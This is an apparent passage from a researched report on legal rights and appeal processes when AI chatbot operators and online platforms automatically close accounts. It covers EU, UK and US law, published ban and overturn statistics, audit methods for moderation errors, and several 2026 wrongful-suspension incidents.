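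Age checks are similar. If OpenAI keeps an adult in teen mode because Persona estimated their age as 16, that estimate could count as the decision, provided the effect is significant enough. If staff nearly always follow a classifier when closing accounts, the ruling also makes it harder for the operator to argue that the classifier only advises them.

The user can also ask how the system reached its result. In case C-203/22, decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract for 10 euros a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court of Justice held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A mathematical formula wouldn't be enough. An acceptable explanation could show how far different data would have changed the result.

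For a banned chatbot user, that might mean learning what kind of activity led to the ban and whether proof of permission would have prevented it. An operator could object that such details would help attackers or reveal trade secrets. Under the ruling, it can't refuse just by claiming trade secrets. It has to show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the user may see.

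### What makes a human review real

A company can avoid Article 22 by having a person make the decision, so it matters how much that person has to do. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered this in a case about drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that Uber hadn't shown that their involvement was "much more than a purely symbolic act." Uber hadn't explained the reviewers' qualifications, and nobody had spoken to the drivers before deactivating their accounts. The court treated the deactivations as automated decisions and ordered Uber to explain the reasoning behind them.

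The authorities' 2018 guidelines set a similar standard. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. Routinely approving whatever the software recommends doesn't meet this standard. The DSA requires less. Under Article 20, qualified staff only have to supervise the answers to complaints, so a company could arguably let software draft every answer if those staff had real oversight of the process.

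A careful first decision can leave the user with fewer rights. If OpenAI's staff genuinely assess a conversation flagged for violence before they close the account, the closure isn't solely automated, so Article 22 gives the user no right to have a second person review it. Any right to an appeal would then have to come from the DSA, a contract or national law.

### A proposal to loosen Article 22

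These rules may change because the Commission proposed a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, on November 19, 2025 (European Parliament, *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*). According to EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, the proposal would move Article 22 away from a ban with limited exceptions. The Commission's text would let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. Many operators could then automate account closures with less fear of a challenge, although the right to human intervention would remain.

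The governments of the member states appear to have resisted the change. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early compromise text in the Council, where those governments negotiate, had dropped it. The Council agreed its negotiating position on October 21, 2026, as announced in its *Digital rulebook* (2026). Talks on the final law can't begin until the European Parliament agrees its own position, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. That may take a while, since the privacy group noyb analyzed more than 1,000 proposed amendments to the privacy rules for its *Ranking*. As of early December 2026, the existing Article 22 is still the law.

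### Rules for workers and high-risk systems

The EU's strongest protection against automated account closures covers workers. Under the Platform Work Directive of 2024, a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate the account of a delivery rider or anyone else who works through a digital labor platform. The platform must give the worker written reasons by the day the decision takes effect, and must answer a request for review within two weeks. Member states had until December 2, 2026 to write these rules into national law. The directive doesn't cover people who only subscribe to a chatbot, even if they use it to earn a living, because that isn't platform work.

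Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when somebody uses a high-risk AI system to help make a significant decision about them. The Act lists the relevant uses, which include hiring, education, credit scoring and policing, but not enforcing a chatbot's terms of use. A selfie-based age estimate is a closer case, because the list includes some systems that use biometric data to sort people by protected characteristics. The simplification measures that the European Parliament approved in June, described in its *AI Act* (2026), keep this risk-based approach.

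### Britain and the United States

The UK has kept its own version of the GDPR since leaving the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of that version with new rules, in force since February 2026. Companies can now make significant decisions by software alone in more situations, though stricter limits still apply to sensitive data such as health records. People still have the right to be told about the decision, respond to it, obtain human intervention and contest it. The Act defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement," which is roughly the test the Amsterdam court applied to Uber. Since June 2026, companies have also had to acknowledge data protection complaints within 30 days.

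Americans have no general right to appeal a closed account. Their position depends mainly on the operator's contract, which may let the operator end the service at its discretion or require private arbitration. The constitutional right to free speech doesn't help, because it restricts only the government. In *Prager University v. Google* (2020), a federal appeals court held that YouTube, as a private company, doesn't have to follow the First Amendment when it moderates videos. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act also protects online services that restrict material in good faith because they find it objectionable.

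A user could still sue for breach of contract, for instance over a prepaid subscription. State law adds little for now. From January 2027, California will require many businesses that automate significant decisions to offer an opt-out or an appeal, but these rules cover decisions about matters such as lending, housing, jobs and health care.

### A paying user whose account is closed

Suppose a man in Munich who writes crime stories as a hobby pays for Claude. He spends an evening asking how a poisoner might avoid detection. A classifier flags his questions as murder planning, and an automated system closes his account with no human involved. His contract is with Anthropic Ireland, the company named in Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025).

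He should use Anthropic's appeal form first, since it is free and may be the quickest way to get his account back. In the same message, he can invoke Article 22, ask for a person to review the closure, and explain the stories. He can argue that canceling a paid contract is a legal effect. If Anthropic answers that a person reviewed the case, he can ask what that person looked at and whether they had the power to decide differently.

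He can also request a copy of his personal data under Article 15 of the GDPR. This right applies even if a human closed the account. If Anthropic doesn't respond properly, he can complain free of charge to his local data protection authority or go to court.

German contract law may help him more than the DSA. In July 2021, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that Facebook couldn't rely on its terms to delete posts and block accounts, because the terms didn't guarantee users notice, reasons and a chance to respond. Facebook had to notify users before blocking their accounts. That case concerned public speech on a huge social network, so a court might demand less of a chatbot company. EU rules on unfair consumer terms also cast doubt on clauses that let a business keep money for services it hasn't yet supplied, which supports his refund claim. As a consumer, he can normally sue in Germany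 even though the company is in Ireland.

| What he wants | Prospects | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of his data | Good | Anthropic may withhold details that affect other people or its trade secrets |
| A refund for unused time | Fairly good | He may have to sue over a small sum |
| Review by a person | Reasonable | Anthropic may show that a person already decided |
| Specific reasons for the closure | Reasonable | The DSA may not apply to private conversations, and the GDPR right depends on automation |
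| A decision from an independent dispute body | Poor | Claude's chat function is probably not an online platform, and the result wouldn't bind Anthropic |
| Access while he waits | Poor | Neither the DSA nor Article 22 provides it, so he would need an emergency court order |

The consumer rules probably wouldn't protect a security engineer who used the account for her job. The GDPR would, because it applies to individuals whatever their reason for using the service. But if her employer held the contract, canceling it would end the employer's rights, and she would have to show that losing access affected her personally.

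### Do individual appeals make a system legitimate?

In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, the legal scholar Abiri (2026) treats a system as legitimate if the people subject to it believe it exercises power rightfully. An accurate classifier can fail this test if it closes an account for good reason but the user never learns the reason, because the closure then looks arbitrary. Abiri draws on research by the psychologist Tom Tyler, which found that people are more willing to accept even unfavorable decisions when authorities explain them and let them have their say. An appeal to an impartial reviewer with the power to put things right therefore corrects mistakes and also gives people who lose a reason to accept the result.

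One reply is that the operator is still in charge. Abiri accepts this and discusses Meta's Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews some of the company's moderation decisions. The board's procedures can justify how Meta uses its power over speech, but they can't justify Meta having that power. The same applies to an AI company that writes the rules, trains the classifier and hears the appeals. Abiri thinks part of the remedy is public law that binds private operators and lets the people affected help shape the rules.

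Another reply is that appeals deal with one case at a time and leave the system unchanged. The legal scholar Evelyn Douek made this criticism of social media moderation in 2022, arguing that regulators should look more at how companies design their systems and less at individual posts. If the classifier can't tell crime fiction from a murder plot, the man in Munich may get his account back, but the next crime writer will lose theirs. Anyone who doesn't appeal stays banned. Article 20 of the DSA has this weakness because it requires a platform to reverse a wrong decision but not to fix the software that made it.

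Douek's point seems right about the system as a whole. A company that grants appeals but keeps repeating the same error has shown only that persistent users can escape it. Abiri's version of the second look partly answers this, since its remedies would fix the rules as well as the outcomes. The DSA also addresses some of the wider problem by requiring services to report how many complaints led to reversals and to give indicators of how accurate their automated tools are, although small companies are mostly exempt. The largest services must also assess the risks their systems create for fundamental rights.

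But individual appeals would still be necessary if the system were changed. Even if Anthropic retrained the classifier so that it never again misclassified fiction as a threat, the man in Munich would stay locked out until somebody reopened his case.

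## What appeal records and audits show

Most banned users never appeal. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026 and received 398,000 appeals, about one for every 29 bans. It overturned 42,000 bans, or roughly one in 270. These totals come from Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* page (2026), which the company updates every six months.

### Anthropic's figures since 2024

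The earlier rows in the table come from Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025), its *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) and the January 2026 edition of the same page. Anthropic rounds its totals, so the rates are approximate.

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Overturned | Appeal rate | Overturn rate | Overturned per 10,000 bans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 3.3% | 4.2% | 14 |
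| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.9% | 14 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6% | 3.3% | 12 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5% | 10.6% | 37 |

Bans rose almost eightfold between the last two periods. The appeal rate hardly changed, but the overturn rate more than tripled, which could be a good or bad sign.

Anthropic may have banned more people by mistake. It probably needed broader automated detection to ban an extra ten million accounts in half a year, and a system tuned to catch more abusers tends to catch more innocent people too.

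Or the reviews may have improved. If staff rejected appeals too readily in 2025, better training or a fairer standard would have raised the overturn rate without any change in the accuracy of the bans. Users may also have started sending better evidence.

The mix of bans may also have changed. In August 2025 Anthropic listed only violations of its Usage Policy as grounds for a ban. By January 2026 it had added violations of its terms of service and of its policy on supported regions. Suppose, hypothetically, that Anthropic overturns 3% of the misuse bans that users appeal and 20% of the location bans. If location bans grew from 2% of appeals to 45%, the overall overturn rate would rise from about 3% to nearly 11%, even though Anthropic judged each kind as accurately as before. However, the new wording already applied to the figures for late 2025, when the overturn rate was still low, so a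 change in the mix could explain the rise only if it came later.

A backlog can't explain much of the rise. Anthropic doesn't say whether the 42,000 overturned bans all date from the same six months, so some could be from 2025. But at the old overturn rate, it would have reversed only about 13,000 bans in early 2026. The other 29,000 equal more than half of all the appeals it received in late 2025.

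Anthropic could settle most of this with data it presumably holds. Separate overturn rates for each ground would reveal a change in the mix. To check whether the bans became less accurate, the same reviewers could judge random samples of bans from 2025 and 2026 under the same rules. They could also review again the appeals that Anthropic rejected in 2025. If they granted many of them on the same evidence, the earlier reviews were probably too strict.

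### What OpenAI and Google publish

OpenAI doesn't give comparable worldwide totals. The figures for the first half of 2026 on its *Trust & transparency* page cover government requests for data and 126,597 reports about child safety, but not bans or appeals.

OpenAI publishes its EU complaint data in separate spreadsheets with its DSA report. The data aren't easy to compare with Anthropic's worldwide totals, partly because OpenAI counts warnings as suspensions of service. Dividing complaints by suspensions would therefore mix people who had lost access with people who hadn't. Anthropic's EU report covers only parts of Claude.ai, and Anthropic notes that the official template doesn't always suit a service like Claude.

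According to OpenAI's EU report for 2024, a human agent reviewed appeals against closed accounts. The company's current appeal instructions don't identify who decides. In 2024, staff had usually also reviewed the individual violations that led to a closure, and human raters periodically checked the automated systems. The report's section on error rates doesn't include one for closed accounts. The figure OpenAI gives there is a 42% improvement in an internal test of its moderation model.

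Google doesn't appear to publish ban or appeal figures for its Gemini chatbot. The Google DSA reports listed by the European Commission cover Maps, Play, Search, Shopping and YouTube.

### Complaints to social media companies and online shops

Other online platforms have published far more, because the DSA requires them to report the outcomes of complaints. In the law's first two years, they reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users challenged, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026).

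That is about three times Anthropic's latest overturn rate, but the two rates are only roughly comparable. Many of these complaints concerned a single post or product listing, which a reviewer can judge by looking at it, whereas a chatbot ban may depend on a long series of conversations.

Reversal rates also vary widely between platforms. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* adds up the official tables for the largest services in the second half of 2025. The tally is unofficial and the companies reported the figures themselves, so it deserves some caution. The services that disclosed outcomes reversed their decisions in 39.1% of 45.3 million complaints. The rate was 93.5% at the clothing retailer SHEIN, 67.1% at Amazon, 46.2% at TikTok, 11.8% at Snapchat and 9.6% at YouTube. Google Search reported 17.8 million complaints but did not disclose their outcomes.

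Differences in the complaints they receive may explain part of the tenfold gap between SHEIN's and YouTube's overturn rates, so the gap does not measure how careless each service is. A SHEIN seller may only need to supply a missing document to get a listing restored, while YouTube may receive more hopeless complaints. YouTube also imposed 1.5 million of the 1.65 million suspensions for manifestly unfounded complaints across the largest services in those six months. A low overturn rate can therefore reflect weak complaints, strict reviewers or both.

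Even the appeal rate is uncertain, because the number of actions differs between sources. In July 2025 the EU introduced standard templates for platforms' transparency reports. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares the first results with a public database to which platforms must submit each decision. TikTok's report contained 259 million actions that it had taken on its own initiative under its terms, but the database contained only 169 million. TikTok's 15.4 million complaints are 6% of the larger number and 9% of the smaller one. LinkedIn's report contained 4 million such actions and the database only 150,000, according to the same paper.

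### Cases that reach an outside body

Very few people take a dispute to an independent body. Maynard counted 14,989 out-of-court disputes in half a year, about one for every 3,000 internal complaints with a disclosed outcome. People who bring these disputes often win, but the win rates need careful interpretation.

Appeals Centre Europe, one of the certified bodies, handles disputes about Facebook, Instagram, Pinterest, Threads, TikTok and YouTube, but not about any AI chatbot. Figures in its *Transparency Report* (2026) imply that it decided 88% of about 10,300 cases in the user's favor in the year to March 2026. The center may rule for the user by default if the platform doesn't provide the disputed content within 30 days of a request. It made 7,378 such decisions, so in most cases nobody judged whether the platform had been right.

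The center was able to examine the content in only about 2,900 cases, and it disagreed with the platform in 59% of them. That figure is a poor measure of wrongful restrictions, because most of the cases came from people who wanted somebody else's post taken down. The center sided with users in 52% of challenges to the removal of their own content and 35% of challenges to an account suspension.

Account suspensions are the closest match to a chatbot ban, but there is little evidence about them. The center received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspended accounts, but got the content it needed in fewer than 150. Meta supplied it in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 cases. Some platforms said they couldn't find the content. If platforms are more willing to provide evidence when it supports them, 35% is too low an estimate for suspensions in general.

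In one successful case, a TikTok user in Romania who had lost an account over alleged hate speech went to the center in March 2025. In May, TikTok sent the center the post that had led to the suspension. The center found that the post didn't degrade anyone from a protected group and recommended restoring it and removing the strike against the account, which TikTok did. The center takes 65 days on average to decide a case.

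A win may also have no effect, since these rulings aren't binding. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reviews the 2025 reports of five out-of-court bodies. Two of the researchers work for User Rights, the Berlin body that supplies much of the data. User Rights found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of concluded cases and in 72.1% of those that received a substantive legal review. But only 69% of people with a complaint about TikTok ultimately got what they wanted, and fewer than 7% of those with a complaint about Meta's platforms did.

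| Reviewer and type of case | Number of cases | Decided for the user |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: account bans, January–June 2026 | 398,000 | 10.6% |
| Online platforms in the EU: internal complaints, first two years of the DSA | 165 million | 30% |
| Largest services in the EU: internal complaints, July–December 2025 (Maynard) | 45.3 million | 39.1% |
| Appeals Centre Europe: removed content it could examine | Almost 600 | 52% |
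| Appeals Centre Europe: suspended accounts whose content it could examine | Under 150 | 35% |

### When people correct bots without an appeal

All of these figures depend on somebody complaining. On Reddit, volunteer moderators can reverse a bot's decision even if the user doesn't object. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) studied 4.3 million moderation actions from 24 Reddit communities that publish their logs. They called a case disputed if at least two moderators, human or automated, took contrasting actions on the same post or comment.

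Disputed cases accounted for 13.5% of all actions. In 87% of the disputes, a bot acted first and a person made the final decision. In 93% of those, the bot removed content that a person then approved. By another count in the paper, bots were involved in only 46% of disputed activity. This is hard to reconcile with the 87%, so the exact share is uncertain. Either way, the bots erred mostly by removing too much.

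Moderators who reversed a bot's decision were mostly fixing obvious errors. One bot removed a comment containing the word "entrenched" because the letters "tren" matched a filter for a banned topic. Alipour and colleagues also trained a language model to predict the final decision from the text. The model predicted it more accurately in cases where people had reversed a bot than in undisputed cases that people had handled alone.

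These results don't transfer directly to Claude or ChatGPT. The communities volunteered to publish their logs, and many discuss politics or other controversial subjects. The data end in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and many of the bots only matched keywords. A modern classifier is less likely to wrongly flag "entrenched," although Fable's rerouting of "What is protein?" was a similar mistake.

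Still, the study illustrates corrections made without an appeal, which appeal statistics don't count. A user whose comment reappears an hour later may never know that a bot removed it. AI companies could also reverse bad bans without waiting for an appeal, and an overturn rate wouldn't include those reversals.

### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

An overturn rate can greatly overstate or understate the error rate, depending on who appeals. A wrongly banned user may be angry enough to appeal, while a spammer opens another account. Or the spammer may appeal every ban automatically, while the wrongly banned user gives up and switches to a competitor.

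The overturn rate, or the share of appeals granted, depends on who appeals as well as on how many bans were wrong. Suppose an operator bans 1,000 accounts, 100 of them wrongly, and always decides appeals correctly. If 20% of the innocent users and 2% of the guilty ones appeal, the operator gets 38 appeals and grants 20, an overturn rate of 53%. If 5% of the innocent users and 20% of the guilty ones appeal, it gets 185 appeals and grants 5, an overturn rate of 3%.

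Meta's figures show a gap of this kind. The company checks samples of the content it has acted on, including content that nobody appealed. According to its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), about 91% of its actions on Facebook and 92% on Instagram were correct by this measure at the end of June 2026. Its error rate was therefore about 8% or 9%. By Maynard's count, the large social platforms reversed their original action in 30% to 46% of the complaints they decided. The two sets of figures cover different periods and places, but the gap is roughly what one would expect if people with good cases are more likely to complain.

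The choice of denominator matters just as much. Meta said in its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content on Facebook and Instagram. Because it had removed less than 1% of all content, mistakes made up a much larger share of removals. An AI company could likewise report a tiny rate of wrongful bans by counting them as a share of all its users.

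Duplicate appeals can also change the approval rate. Automattic, which owns Tumblr, reported in one of its DSA reports that it approved 42% of user appeals, but a tenth of all the appeals were duplicates. Without them, the rate would be 47%. Anthropic doesn't say whether its 398,000 appeals include duplicates.

### A minimum number of wrongful decisions

Appeals can still provide some information about the error rate. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, 2026) argues that granted appeals set a minimum on the number of wrongful decisions. The paper is theoretical, and its three authors, who work at Meta, haven't tested the method on real records.

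Nobody knows how many of a platform's removals were wrong. But if every reversal on appeal corrects a mistake, at least as many removals were wrong as were reversed. The error rate is therefore at least the number of reversals divided by the total number of removals.

The minimum holds no matter who appeals, but if innocent users don't appeal, R gets smaller and the minimum becomes less informative. An estimate is less robust because it depends on the people who appeal being similar to those who don't.

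Some reversals won't correct a wrongful removal. A reviewer may restore an account by mistake or as a goodwill gesture. If these make up a share e of the R reversals, at least (1 − e) × R removals were wrongful.

In the paper's illustration, a platform promises that no more than 3% of its removals will be wrong. It removes a million items, so this error budget allows 30,000 mistakes. Users then win 47,000 appeals, which means at least 4.7% of the removals were apparently wrong and the platform broke its promise.

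The platform could object that some of those appeals shouldn't have succeeded, but it met its target only if no more than 30,000 of the 47,000 reversals were correct. At least 17,000 of the appeals it granted, or 36.2%, would have to have been mistakes.

The platform can detect the breach before all the appeals arrive, because the count of genuine reversals can only go up. With 47,000 reversals eventually due, it would detect the breach at the 30,001st, after about 64% of them. A platform heading for 150,000 would detect it after 20%.

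A low count, on the other hand, proves nothing, because a platform can lower R by rejecting more appeals without correcting any mistakes. Agarwal and colleagues therefore want platforms to report a low count as "no contradiction detected", not as a sign of good quality. They also want outsiders to set the counting rules in advance, because the platform controls most of the inputs.

### Applying the minimum to Anthropic

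Taken at face value, Anthropic's 42,000 overturned bans mean that at least 0.37% of its bans in early 2026 were wrong. But that conclusion depends on several assumptions that the public totals may not meet.

- **Same group of decisions.** Every reversal has to belong to one of the bans in the total. Anthropic reports both numbers for the same six months, but some of the reversals may concern bans from 2025.
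- **One reversal per ban.** If a user wins an appeal, gets banned again over the same conduct and wins again, the records need to keep the two decisions apart.
- **Same evidence.** The reviewer has to judge what the original system saw. If the security engineer sends a letter from her employer and gets her account back, the first decision may have been reasonable given what was known then.
- **Same rules.** A more lenient standard on appeal, or a change of policy in the meantime, can produce a reversal without an original mistake. If Anthropic started serving a new country and let banned users from there back in, those bans would still have been correct when it imposed them.
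- **Competent review.** Mistaken reversals inflate the count, although the break-even calculation allows for some of them.

Even if Anthropic met all of these conditions, the minimum would be weak. If it decided all 398,000 appeals correctly, the 42,000 overturned bans were wrong and the other 356,000 were right, but the figures don't cover the 11 million bans that nobody appealed. The true error rate could therefore be anywhere from 0.4% to 97%. The top of that range is absurd, but ruling it out requires evidence from outside the appeal record.

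Low participation also limits what the method can detect. Even if Anthropic had granted every appeal, the minimum rate of wrongful bans would have been only 3.5%. The method therefore could not have shown that the company broke a promise to keep wrongful bans below 5%, however many bans were wrongful.

Anthropic hasn't published such a promise alongside its totals, and European law doesn't require one. The DSA's accuracy indicators cover only past performance, and the law doesn't define "accuracy." Agarwal and colleagues point out that a company could define it as the share of its decisions that weren't overturned on appeal. Appeals then couldn't serve as an independent check on the accuracy figure, because the figure would be calculated from them.

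By Maynard's tally, TikTok reversed about 7.1 million decisions in late 2025, equal to 2.8% of the 259 million actions in its own report. TikTok also reported that its automated systems were right about 97.6% of the content they acted on, which implies an error rate of 2.4%. The two percentages don't necessarily conflict, because they may cover different decisions. The complaints may include decisions by human moderators, posts that TikTok left up, or removals from before July, and the reversals include partial ones. Someone with access to TikTok's records would have to match each reversal to a specific automated decision before drawing any conclusion.

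### Auditing the decisions nobody appeals

Auditing a random sample of bans can close most of the gap between 0.4% and 97%. If auditors checked 1,000 of Anthropic's 11.4 million bans and found 50 mistakes, the estimated error rate would be about 5%, plus or minus roughly 1.4 percentage points, or between about 420,000 and 720,000 wrongful bans. Checking 1,000 bans would take far less work than reviewing 398,000 appeals.

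Meta already audits its enforcement on posts. Its *Precision* (2025) describes how reviewers label samples of the content it has acted on, in several languages. Two people may review the same item, with a third to break ties. Meta admits that its labelers make mistakes and that the measure doesn't yet cover every kind of enforcement. OpenAI's raters check the outputs of its systems, but the company hasn't published what they found about closed accounts.

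Auditing a sample also misses some errors. Auditors usually work from the operator's rulebook, so they can't detect that the rulebook is wrong. They may also lack a crucial fact. An auditor who reads only the engineer's conversations can't tell whether the login page belongs to her firm, and would probably uphold the original decision. To find such facts, auditors could contact a random selection of banned users who never appealed and ask for their side. Some wouldn't answer and others would lie, but users would have a chance to show that they had permission.

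Agarwal and colleagues show that comparing an audit with appeal results tests the audit and the appeal count, not the quality of moderation. Suppose an audit concludes that at most 20,000 of a million removals were wrong, and then users win 25,000 appeals. If each reversal corrected a real mistake, at least 25,000 removals were wrong, so the audit's limit was too low. An accurate audit would have set a limit at least as high as the number of mistakes, so genuine reversals would not have exceeded it, however bad the moderation was.

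Random samples of bans also can't reveal wrongful restorations. Agarwal and colleagues suggest checking for these with a blind re-review of granted appeals. A second reviewer would judge the original decision without knowing that the appeal succeeded, since knowing might tempt the reviewer to agree with the outcome. The result would also replace the guess about how many reversals were genuine. In the illustration, if 10% of reversals proved mistaken, 42,300 genuine ones would remain, still well over the budget of 30,000, but if 40% did, 28,200 would remain, which is within the budget.

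The same method works for rejected appeals, where it would catch wrongful bans that the first reviewer upheld. Appeals Centre Europe does something similar from outside the company, but it reviews only the cases users bring to it, and it knows the platform's decision.

An operator can also submit test cases to which it already knows the answer. It might create an account, use it for authorized security testing, let the system ban it and then appeal with good evidence. A second account would make the same appeal with a forged letter. The two cases would show whether the appeal process rejects a valid appeal or accepts a fraudulent one, and how long each decision takes. However, invented cases may be tidier than real ones, and testers won't think of everything users do.

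| Audit design | Mistakes it catches | Where it falls short | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of all restrictions | Wrongful restrictions, including ones nobody appealed | Can't detect mistakes in the rulebook or missing evidence | Meta, for posts; no published results for AI account bans |
| Blind re-review of granted appeals | Wrongful restorations | Covers only people who appealed and won | Proposed by Agarwal and colleagues, who haven't carried it out |
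| Blind re-review of rejected appeals | Wrongful restrictions that survived an appeal | Leaves out people who never appealed | Appeals Centre Europe comes close, without blinding or random selection |
| Test cases with known answers | Both kinds of error, and delays | Invented cases may not resemble real ones | AI companies test their classifiers this way, but apparently haven't published tests of their appeals |

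Regular audits under the DSA check whether the largest services comply with the law, but a company could follow the required procedure and still decide many complaints wrongly. In a comparison by the accounting firm KPMG, the auditors most often gave negative opinions on the content moderation duties, especially the handling of internal complaints.

Checking decisions does not necessarily improve them. Agarwal and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Ames and others of the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which had randomly selected between 5% and 10% of its draft decisions for an extra quality review. The review had no appreciable effect on how often a higher court later sent cases back. An operator that audits its bans would need to check whether the audits improve its decisions.

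Outsiders have tested one of OpenAI's reporting channels, but not its appeals. In the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*, researchers from the campaign group posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin and reported harmful content through OpenAI's European form. They got a response to one report in 20. Testing appeals from outside would be harder, because researchers would first have to get accounts banned, and some of those bans might be deserved.

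## What incidents reveal about recovery

Outsiders can rarely test an appeal process, but they can observe one when an operator makes a public mistake. Five incidents from 2026 are documented well enough to trace from the error to the people who didn't regain access. Two happened at OpenAI and one each at Google, Discord and Meta. The cases at Meta and at Discord, a chat platform, concern images and posts, not requests to an AI model. The incidents show how recovery fails but not how often, because people who get their accounts back without trouble rarely make the news.

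### OpenAI's mistaken suspensions in June

On June 5, OpenAI began investigating login problems with its services, including the coding tool Codex. Almost two hours later, it announced that "an issue" had wrongly suspended some accounts. It did not give the cause or the number of users affected. Since its first update describes a login problem, OpenAI may have noticed the suspensions as a technical fault rather than through appeals.

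OpenAI restored the accounts in bulk. How long that took depends on which of its announcements counts as the end. It declared all services recovered after 2 hours and 43 minutes, but did not announce that it had restored account access until three hours later. Two hours after that it was still finding more affected users, and it closed the incident at 06:16 UTC the next day. Two monitoring sites that copied these announcements therefore report different durations. Pingoru's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026) gives nearly 17 hours, and Pulsetic's page of the same title (2026) gives less than three.

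Some users on OpenAI's forum say the repair didn't restore their accounts. Madbaron (2026), in *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, described waking before most Americans, finding the account banned and appealing immediately. An automatic reply upheld the ban. Later that day, according to the post, OpenAI told everyone to wait while it fixed the problem, then restored the accounts of people who hadn't appealed. Support told Madbaron that it couldn't override a final appeal decision, but that it understood the frustration, "especially if your appeal was reviewed before a broader fix was in place."

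If this account is right, the users who followed the official procedure fastest had the worst outcomes. But OpenAI's support staff later disputed it in the same thread, writing that Madbaron's ban came a day before the mass suspension and that a specialized team had reviewed the case manually. Madbaron's post gives their timeline some support, because it places the mass ban "probably on Thursday" and June 5 was a Friday.

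The staff also dated the mass suspension to July 5. They almost certainly meant June 5, since the thread was already online in mid-June.

There is stronger evidence that another user, rvarella, belongs to the June 5 group. In *Account Deactivated*, rvarella reported receiving the ban email on that date and then an automated rejection. Support suggested a "reappeal," which rvarella couldn't submit, then confirmed the original outcome and closed the thread. The date is still weak evidence, because Anthropic's bans averaged about 63,000 a day in the first half of 2026, and if OpenAI's numbers are at all similar, it also banned many people on June 5 for ordinary reasons.

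On June 25, OpenAI reported a second, different kind of error that month. A small number of users had lost their subscriptions through mistaken cancellations, and the fix took about ten hours. OpenAI's *Small Number of Users Have Incorrectly Cancelled Subscription* (2026) doesn't mention suspended accounts. Forum users complained about closed accounts in late June, but nothing connects those complaints to the subscription error.

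### The Daybreak Blue error in August

After its verification fault in August, OpenAI removed Daybreak Blue access from everyone affected and made them reapply, rather than restoring access in bulk. OpenAI support told one of them that the fault had affected a limited number of people.

The users had done nothing wrong, but OpenAI hasn't explained what the fault did. If it approved people who didn't qualify, removing their access corrected the error, and a new application makes sense. If it damaged valid approvals, OpenAI could have restored them. The company's statement fits the first explanation somewhat better, since it describes correcting the fault and removing access as a single step.

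Three users described losing access and what followed in a forum thread, *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026). The first had used the program for more than a month before losing access without an email or a warning. Support confirmed the fault and advised reapplying. The new check found the user ineligible, and support then said it could neither restore the earlier result nor change the new one. The second user reported losing access on August 19 and getting the same ineligibility message. The third exchanged more than 20 messages with an AI support system, turned on extra security and verified again, without learning why they had lost access.

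None of the three had regained access when they posted. If people complete the process and still can't get in, OpenAI tells them to reply to the email that asked them to verify again, which doesn't help those who never got that email.

### Google's suspension of a developer

On November 28, a developer named Noah posted a screenshot of his disabled Google account. Google's coding app, Antigravity, required him to pass an identity check before using its models, and Google disabled the account while he was attempting the check, as Sharma reported in *A Google account ban just went viral* (2026). It was a secondary account, but the post alarmed other developers because a Google account often holds a person's email, photos and logins for other services.

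Millions of people saw the post. An employee of Google DeepMind publicly promised a fix, and Noah had his account back within a day. Google called the suspension "a mistake on our part" and said it had nothing to do with AI use. It blamed automated systems that look for hijacked accounts, and said they produce false positives in rare cases, but didn't give a rate.

Google also said that it normally warns people who misuse Gemini or Antigravity first, then disables only the service they misused. If Google's explanation is correct, this approach wouldn't have protected Noah, because the system that suspended him wasn't enforcing the rules on AI use. The more relevant promise is that Google is greatly expanding verification by text message, so that more users can lift a mistaken suspension themselves.

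A complaint from the same weekend shows the limits of both promises. Ed Andersen, another developer, said Google froze his payments account after he tried to buy fried chicken with his Android phone. The freeze stopped his advertising income and suspended his YouTube channel from the program that pays creators. He didn't say he had lost his whole Google account, though many people who shared the story seem to have thought he had. The DeepMind employee contacted him directly too. Sharma points out that most people in this position have only the appeal form.

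### Discord's banned chessboards

Discord's system compares uploaded images with known harmful material. In 2026, it wrongly matched harmless pictures, including chessboards and screenshots from the game Minecraft. One user said Discord had permanently suspended their account after mistaking a Minecraft screenshot for child sexual abuse material, according to Dellinger's *Discord Goes Ban-Happy, Suspends People for Benign Images* (2026).

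Discord expects false matches, and its system is supposed to respond by pausing the user's uploads until a staff member has looked at the image. Because of a bug, it banned the account instead. Staff then reviewed the images and cleared the users, but the same bug kept the bans in place. GMX's *Discord apologises for bug which mistakenly banned over 8,000 accounts* (2026) quotes Discord's figures of about 8,200 accounts from May until early July, plus 200 more over one weekend. Discord's chief technology officer put the earlier bans at about 8,000.

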